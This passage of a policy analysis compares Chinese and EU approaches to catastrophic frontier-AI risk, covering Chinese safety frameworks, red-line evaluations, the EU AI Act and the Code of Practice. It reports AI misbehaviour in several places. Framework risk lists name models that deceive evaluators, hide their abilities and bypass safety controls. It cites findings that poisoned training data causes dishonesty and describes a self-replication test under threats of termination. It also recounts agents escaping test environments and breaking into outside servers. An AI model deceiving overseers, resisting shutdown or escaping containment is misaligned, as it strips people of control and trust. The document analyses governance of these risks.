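China's guidance covers extreme risks much better than its laws do. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), China's cybersecurity standards body, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). The framework warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. It also covered loss of control, including the possibility that AI will obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power (Outlook India, *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*).

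Ministers had described nearly the same two dangers in Seoul four months earlier, in the statement China did not join. China's absence from it therefore doesn't mean that Chinese experts dismissed those dangers.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025 with finer risk categories and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The framework is not binding, and sector regulators would have to adapt the grading to their own fields.

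This method suits a medical chatbot better than a frontier model under development. A model that could break into other companies' servers might get only a moderate grade because few researchers use it.

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, having developed it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its list of risks includes models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and bypass safety controls. But the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capability, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

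李, writing for the Korean news site OhmyNews, describes a grading system with five levels and an annex on agents. Under the annex, each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. A company that retires an agent should revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running.

Version 3.0 also treats supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. If Chinese negotiators used this list to decide what a shared ceiling should cover, they could present American chip controls as a safety problem alongside loss of control. That would make it harder to arrange the narrow technical talks that some American analysts want.

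### Yellow and red lines from Shanghai

The July 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is closer to a real ceiling. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching one. The updated version's red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

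One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", as Zhang and colleagues quote it. To see how close a model is to that line, a developer runs tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. The developer then considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and which steps towards a weapon it makes possible. If the model is in the yellow zone, the developer adds safeguards and oversight before going ahead. Restrictions on development or release apply only at a red line.

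Developers decide whether a model has crossed one of these red lines by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, so the lines are less absolute than an outright ban. Two governments could adopt the same Shanghai red lines and still disagree about whether a model crosses them, as A and B did with their probability limit.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper arguing that safety should advance in step with capability, proposed the yellow line as a complement to existing company policies such as Anthropic's. Chinese and American developers who use such thresholds therefore already share some of the method, which might help negotiators.

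Most leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, which makes a yellow zone hard to manage because developers can no longer rely on filters and customer checks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion text by Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), addresses this problem. It recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models and tests in which evaluators first strip out the safeguards. In the red zone, the developer suspends release.

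Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The staged release is progress for a company that had missed the Paris deadline for a safety framework, although the new text is guidance for the industry, not a binding limit on Z.AI.

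Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society can withstand the harm, so the same model could be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and screening of DNA orders but unacceptable in one without them. This is reasonable for a service confined to one country. But anyone can download open weights anywhere, so the threshold for open models would have to suit the least protected country, and the framework doesn't explain how a developer in Beijing should judge what that country can withstand.

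The companion text leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. This seems premature, because a developer can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people are running.

### What the evaluations found

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against these lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports the first round, covered seven risk areas and found no model in the red zone. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people.

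Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the work in February with 13 models. Eight were Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen3-max and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and five were American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The update covered five areas:

- **Hacking:** The models solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed ones that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from errors.
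- **Persuasion:** Newer reasoning models were much better at it than earlier ones. A training method that makes models harder to persuade cut the shift in their opinions by up to 62 per cent.
- **Deception:** Corrupting only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas.
- **Uncontrolled AI research:** Some agents picked up unsafe habits as they added to their own memory and tools. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection.
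- **Self-replication:** Researchers added a scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination, to see whether it copies itself to survive.

The researchers did not update the biological and chemical tests, so the newer results are least helpful on the danger most like a classic catastrophe. The hacking result was also soon out of date. Testing ended on 31 January, and by July OpenAI's agents were carrying out an attack that lasted days. In August, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

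Concordia AI runs a separate monitor that scores models by risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest score rose within a year by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. In August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though this has no consequences under Chinese law.

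### What companies promise and publish

The 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 promised to test their models but did not say what results would make them stop. A newer version of the commitments includes assessing the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. That wording does not cover a model that acts on its own.

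DeepSeek says it tests its models for safety throughout development and recommends that a person approve an AI agent's significant actions, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

Outsiders can check very little of how China grades AI risk. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks.

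The count probably makes the companies look worse than they are, since many of the 857 models must be small or minor, and the firms may test privately. But private tests do little to help a foreign government decide whether to trust a Chinese promise. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable American figure.

The China AI Safety and Development Association cannot fill this gap on its own, because it has no authority to order a test or block a release. Chinese research institutions launched it in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has mainly represented China in discussions abroad. Another body, most likely the CAC, would have to back a Chinese promise.

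### Four hours to report, but only to the state

Since 2025, China has given most network operators four hours from discovering a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident to report it to the provincial internet regulator, whereas the three American state laws allow at least 72 hours. But the Chinese rules cover network security in general, so it is unclear whether a company would have to report an AI agent that escaped its restrictions without damaging anything.

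TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services sorts incidents into four levels of severity, based on who is affected, business losses and harm to society. Its examples of serious incidents include grave violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks. Providers should report such incidents immediately if, for instance, five happen within 24 hours or more than 10,000 users are affected. Concordia AI found that the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly.

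The public may never hear about an incident. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the 2025 rules do not require public disclosure, although US federal law has no comprehensive requirement either. He found Chinese technical papers that describe agents exploiting network access and crashing internal systems, but none that reports a breakout from a properly secured test environment. That could mean no breakout has happened, or that nobody has publicly reported one. Z.AI also removed a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and now plans to publish new findings through state databases.

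### Is it all about content control?

Critics argue that Chinese AI regulation is mostly censorship presented as safety, and the enforcement record supports them. Penalties have mainly concerned forbidden content and missing registrations, according to Mondaq, and the numerical standards for chatbots also measure forbidden content. Official attention to catastrophic misuse has been inconsistent too. One central government white paper discussed AI-driven risks for chemical weapons but not in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, although government bodies have mentioned the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

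But officials' attention widened in 2026. On 8 May the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contrasts with the earlier focus on content, registration and data. The agencies identified "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. These steps are hard to explain as censorship, because an agent can break into a server without producing any forbidden content.

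Content control has also given China administrative tools needed to enforce a risk ceiling. The CAC already keeps a register of models, requires tests before launch and can take a service offline. It could add a test of whether models help users make biological weapons far more easily than a government that had to create these tools first. It would still have to extend its oversight to models that companies use only internally.

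Beijing uses its domestic rules as evidence abroad. The day after version 3.0 of the framework came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, cited it while calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The framework is evidence that China takes this danger seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that AI in China always remains under human control, because developers have no legal duty to stop when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

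China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could change that. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike TC260's framework, the standard would bind companies. If it barred agents unless they passed a test of whether they stay within their permissions, China would have a national limit on one form of loss of control. If it only required developers to keep logs and offer an off switch, it would be useful but would not set a ceiling on risk.

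## Precaution and systemic risk in the European Union's position

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable models have had binding duties since August 2025, while China has only begun to draft a binding rule for AI agents that might escape control. The EU duties apply before anyone has proved a model dangerous, so they seem to apply the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious potential harm. But the Act does not define a maximum acceptable level of danger.

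### Precaution in EU law

The EU treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy without defining it. Garnett and Parsons, in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, note that it now also covers public health and consumer safety. It has no universally accepted definition, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), and the Commission, UNESCO and the European Environment Agency have each proposed their own.

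The European Commission set out its version of the principle in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, authorities may stop the distribution of a product or order its withdrawal when data are too incomplete to evaluate a risk fully.

The European Commission attached conditions to this power. A measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen. They must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data arrive. They should treat similar cases alike, and they may require the manufacturer or another party to produce the missing evidence. The Commission presented these guidelines partly as a guard against "a disguised form of protectionism".

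The EU can ban a product on limited evidence of risk, as a dispute over animal feed shows. Farmers used the antibiotic virginiamycin to make animals grow faster, and scientists worried that resistance to it would spread to bacteria that infect people. Ministers banned the drug as a growth promoter in 1998, although the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued and lost. The EU's Court of First Instance held in 2002 that authorities need not wait for full proof of a risk, but may not act on a purely hypothetical one. By that test, precautionary limits to prevent loss of control over AI would have been harder to justify in 2023, when the evidence was mostly theoretical, than after the break-in at Hugging Face.

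### What counts as systemic risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it. For example, if a hospital, a bank and an electricity company all use one model, a method of bypassing its safeguards could work against all three.

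This definition covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws. The examples in the Act's preamble include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination and disinformation. The definition has no numerical threshold for harm like the states' 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition compares models with one another rather than with a fixed level of danger. If every leading model became twice as dangerous, the category would contain the same models, with the same duties.

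### The compute presumption

Regulators can't easily rank models by capability, and they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they know early whether a model will exceed that threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out.

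Engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 in Biden's order and the American state laws.

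The presumption based on training compute can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is about a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek's own tests put the model close to the best American models of the time. Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its test results, number of users and other criteria. It can also change the threshold.

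A provider can also argue under Article 52 that its model does not belong in the category, but it bears the burden of proving that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The presumption concerns what the model can do, so a company would have a good case if its expensive training run produced a mediocre model, but a poor one if the model matched its strongest competitors, even with excellent safeguards. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category.

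Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

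### How precautionary the Act is

Garnett and Parsons classify uses of the precautionary principle by the severity of the potential harm, the standard of evidence, and the regulatory response. The Act sets a very low standard of evidence for very severe harms, since a count of operations triggers the duties even without evidence that the particular model could hurt anyone. But the duties are mild by European standards.

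| | Evidence of harm needed | What the law does | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginiamycin in animal feed | Some signs that resistance could spread | Bans its use for growth | The authorities |
| New medicines | None | Forbids sale without authorisation | The manufacturer |
| AI models above 10^25 operations | None | Requires testing, mitigation and incident reports | The developer |

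Most specialists agree that the precautionary principle does not call for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Under a stricter definition, a product must stay off the market until somebody shows it is safe. EU medicines law meets that definition, but the AI Act does not, because a developer needs no permission to release a model.

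The Act fits less well with the Commission's own condition that a measure be proportionate to a chosen level of protection, because it requires providers of frontier models to mitigate systemic risk without specifying how much may remain. In its 2000 communication, the Commission called the judgment of acceptable risk "an entirely political responsibility", as quoted in CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*. Under the AI Act, companies make that judgment first, and they write their own acceptance criteria if they follow the EU's code of practice.

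The legislators did make that political judgment for particular uses. As passed in 2024, Article 5 bans eight practices. The ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, but the ban on indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases applies whatever the chance of harm. Outright bans like the second are red lines in binding law. Neither the United States nor China has legally binding red lines for frontier models, but none of the EU's eight bans is directed at weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

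### Models that never reach the market

Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This is odd for a precautionary law, since a dangerous model may do harm while its developer is still testing it.

The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its position that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading makes sense for a model that the developer later sells, because Article 55 covers risks from development and a company can hardly assess those afterwards. It is less convincing for a model that no customer will use, like those behind the Hugging Face attack. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in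 testing, since the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale.

The text gives the Commission's broad reading some support. According to the preamble, a provider's own model is exempt from the duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that breaks into another company's servers fails the second condition. The Commission also seems to be acting on its broad reading. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The report would not have been due if the exemption covered everything that happens in testing.

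No court has ruled on this. For now, the American state laws are clearer, because they explicitly require developers to assess models they use only internally.

### The cost of caution

Critics of the precautionary principle argue that its supporters count the harm a technology might do but ignore the harm people suffer without it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He wrote that the strong form of the principle forbids every course of action, since regulating also creates risks.

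This is a good argument against a crude principle, but the Commission's conditions already require authorities to weigh the costs of a measure against its benefits. For example, the invented model from the discussion of China's formula saves 5,000 lives a year and causes 1,000 expected deaths. Banning it would therefore lose five times as many lives as it saved. A month of testing before release would lose about 400 lives, but if it led to repairs that halved the risk, it would save 500 every year. Weighing costs and benefits in this way is a reason to reject the ban but accept the testing, and Article 55 mostly requires testing.

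The example works only because it includes numbers. Garnett and Parsons describe precaution as a basis for action when uncertainty prevents a full cost-benefit analysis, so requiring that analysis before acting is slightly circular. The Commission wants an economic analysis only "where appropriate and feasible", according to EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, and experts disagree about what should replace it. Defenders of precaution often add that a delayed benefit still arrives eventually, while a catastrophe is permanent. This is true for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die during the delay.

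### From the AI Act to the Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties for frontier models are a compromise. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament voted in June 2023 to add binding rules. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The negotiators settled in December on light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states adopted it on 21 May, the day companies signed the safety commitments in Seoul.

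The political mood had changed by the end of that year. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission that blamed regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. A year later he applied a precautionary argument to regulation itself, calling for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses until the EU better understood the rules' drawbacks. In February 2026 Ursula von der Leyen said competitiveness had been at the top of her agenda "from day one" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the European Parliament plenary debate*, 2026).

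The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, in November 2025. After von der Leyen's speech that September, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* had suggested it might be limited to simpler incident-reporting rules. The proposal went much further and included a delay to the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

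The AI part of the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for high-risk uses that were due in August 2026 and August 2027 now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory regards this as deregulation in partnership with the tech industry, and the charge is partly fair for those uses. But the Omnibus is weak evidence that the EU is retreating on catastrophic risk, because it kept the compute presumption and the duties in Article 55. It also added red lines, though not against catastrophic dangers.

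### "To pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen addressed both of the Commission's concerns in her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026) to the European Parliament on 16 September. She called reviving the economy "our number one priority" and credited 12 omnibus proposals with cutting about €17 billion a year in administrative costs.

But von der Leyen also gave AI's dangers unusual prominence. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) quotes her as saying that models in development would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible". She was also worried about self-improving models and cited agents that had escaped their test environments. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were telling the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models. To pace the frontier." Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes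 her conclusion: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

The phrase came from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published four days earlier. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

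Von der Leyen's commitments were more modest than her warning. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's initiatives, commits the Commission to discussing with the main laboratories how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Under this plan, the companies would set the pace with the EU's help. She gave no date for the meeting and proposed no threshold or duty to halt. She also promised joint work on testing, verification and early warning with Canada, Britain and other "like-minded partners", a phrase that probably does not include China.

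The Commission doesn't think it needs a new law to enforce safeguards. Asked about Amodei's proposal, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to do so. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, since the AI Office can evaluate models and restrict or recall dangerous ones on the EU market, but he told Soares that the Commission has to give the Office the political backing, money and expertise to use them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says more is missing, including clear red lines and a plan for a system whose developer cannot show that it remains under human control. The Act has no such plan, and its red lines do not cover catastrophic dangers, but the AI Office could fill part of the gap by recalling such a system.

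Some member states have gone further than von der Leyen. Six days after her speech, Germany joined the 20-country request at the UN for an institution to deal with capability thresholds. Less than three years earlier, Germany had opposed binding rules for frontier models in the AI Act.

The EU also has less to lose than the United States from slower progress at the frontier. In 2025 von der Leyen said that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*. In 2026 she argued that Europe could get the most value from AI by using it in factories, hospitals and farming, without developing the frontier technology. If the most capable models were limited, a region with that strategy would lose some future benefits but no lead. She still wants more computing power and European AI for national security. The EU might also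 become less willing to accept a ceiling if it had a frontier company to protect, as France and Germany thought they did in 2023.

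## How the EU Code of Practice decides which risks are acceptable

The AI Act does not specify how much systemic risk may remain. Companies can fill that gap with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The fourth covers deciding which risks are acceptable.

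Under the EU Code of Practice, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, which can review it. The Code therefore standardises how companies set a risk ceiling but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a general description of how it will assess and limit the risks from its models. It then puts each model through a full assessment at least once before release. The assessment begins with a list of risks, and four are compulsory:

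- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, if the model makes them much easier or much more harmful
- loss of control
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers.

The updated framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has red lines in almost the same four areas, so European and Chinese experts seem to agree on most of the dangers to look for.

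The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, such as discrimination or the concentration of power. It keeps on the list any that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code cites the precautionary principle and calls for companies to extrapolate from current trends, so a company can't dismiss a danger merely because today's models are too weak to cause it.

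For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside evidence such as past incidents, and tests the model. Some tests have to be open-ended, to reveal unexpected behaviour. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. One company may give a range of percentages and a cost in euros, while another writes only "critical", which makes it hard for the AI Office to compare their estimates.

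### Tiers and the safety margin

For the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers, each corresponding to a level of risk. The highest tier must be one that the model under assessment has not reached. The company must base the tiers on what a model can do, but it may add other measures such as risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues had recommended much the same mix a year earlier, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the chapter.

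For example, a company might define three tiers of hacking ability. A tier 1 model can exploit published flaws in a small firm's network, a tier 2 model can find new flaws with an expert's help, and a tier 3 model can break into a well-defended network alone. If the company's new model is in tier 2, the company must already describe the safeguards that tier 3 would require and estimate when it will have a tier 3 model, so the AI Office gets some warning.

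If the next model reaches tier 3, the company has to add a tier 4. The highest tier therefore rises as models improve, and the Code does not require the company to stop at any tier.

A measurable tier can still be lax. xAI published a framework on 20 August 2025, one of five that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared with the Code. Its criteria for deploying a model included that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and lie in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty test. Anyone with the questions could check both. But the first limit is about as lax as China's chatbot standard, and the second allows a model to lie in almost half of the cases.

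The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. For example, a model might count as tier 3 once it solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking problems. If outsiders have previously got scores 10 points higher than the company's own testers, and better tools may add 5 points after release, the company should treat 45 per cent as the boundary.

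The Code does not specify the size of the margin, and companies have struggled to choose one. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point of danger, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

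### When a risk is not acceptable

If a company finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, or expects them to become so soon, it must fix the problem before it proceeds with development, release or use. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The company can repeat this process as many times as it likes, so a negative finding is more likely to delay a model than to stop it permanently.

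The Code's procedure can lead a developer to decide to stop, but the Code does less to ensure that anyone else can insist on that decision. The company sends the AI Office its full Framework within five business days of adopting it, but can wait until the day it releases a model to send the Model Report, which explains why that model's risks are acceptable. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with the main reasons without delay.

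The AI Office does not approve a model in advance. It can object afterwards, because the Code requires companies to set "appropriate" risk tiers and justify them, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. The Act gives the Office power to restrict or recall the model, but an official who thought a tier far too lax would have to argue that it was not appropriate without an agreed figure to cite.

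The procedure is also less demanding for models that a company never releases. A company must not develop or use a model with unacceptable risks, but the full assessment is required only before release or when something undermines an earlier report. During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it chooses. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Even if it does, OpenAI might have trained and used them internally without a full assessment. After such an incident or a near miss, a signatory may have to reassess its whole Framework.

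### Does it help to write the criteria early?

Supporters of the Code argue that a company binds itself by choosing its risk tiers in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with companies using their discretion around the time of deployment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but have to fix it before they decide on deployment.

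The timing supports this argument when the model is a company's first in the category. The company must finish its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model will exceed the compute threshold. That notice is due early and training usually takes months, so the company may have to commit to the Framework before it knows how capable the model will be.

The argument is weaker for later models because a company can revise its Framework at any time if it records what changed and why. A company that expected an unfavorable test result could move the tier's threshold first, although the AI Office could at least see the change in the changelog.

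### The unacceptable tier in the drafts

The drafters revised this part of the Code before July 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that significant changes were likely. Its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators and sharpened the commitments on reporting.

A draft from early 2025 also had companies separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers, according to a legal news note from Lexis+. METR wrote two sample frameworks for companies to adapt, one based on the third draft and one on the final text. The first begins with "known unacceptable risks" and lists the same four dangers as the final Code. The second (METR, 2025) instead has a section on "risk acceptance determination", followed by estimates of when models will reach higher tiers.

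The final Code, unlike the draft, does not require a company to call any tier unacceptable. This may have changed little in practice, since companies also set the criteria under the draft, and safeguards could make a risk acceptable. But AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, argued a month before the final Code came out that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". A company can now describe the safeguards for each tier without stating a level of risk it would refuse to take.

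### Claude Opus 5.5 and two weapons thresholds

In September 2026 Anthropic, which has signed the Code, found that its new model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its CB-2 threshold, for help with novel ones. Anthropic had found the same for Claude Opus 5 in July. The table summarises the two thresholds in the July version of Anthropic's policy.

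| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds |
| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Potentially as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
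| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic's plan | Filters, access controls, searches for ways around the safeguards, security against theft | Protections at least as strong, for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |

These thresholds specify in advance who might misuse the model, what the model would have to do for them, and roughly how bad the result could be. The fixed comparison with 2023 is especially useful because the standard stays the same as competitors' models become more dangerous.

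They leave the hardest questions to judgement, however, such as when help is "significant" and when a model has replaced a specialist rather than sped up the team. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in high detail, in advance, which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. This is difficult to reconcile with the Code's requirement of measurable tiers. But Anthropic also writes that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so the AI Office may have seen more exact tiers than the public has.

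Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how much these decisions depend on judgement. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on tests that people have to run, which are slow and hard for another evaluator to repeat.

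Anthropic had also changed the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers sounds closer to the old description than to the new one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification that tracks the real danger better, and the new wording is more specific. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change loosened the limit.

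Even a clear finding that a model had reached a threshold would not settle whether its risk was acceptable. Opus 5.5 had reached the CB-1 threshold, which determined the protections it needed. Anthropic then decided that the remaining risk was low enough and released the model with safeguards. A government that wanted to set the ceiling itself would have to take over that decision.

### Who signed

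Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. By 9 September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21, not counting xAI. The reason for the drop is unclear, but the drop probably matters little because the main frontier companies that signed are still listed.

| Position | Companies |
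|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI |

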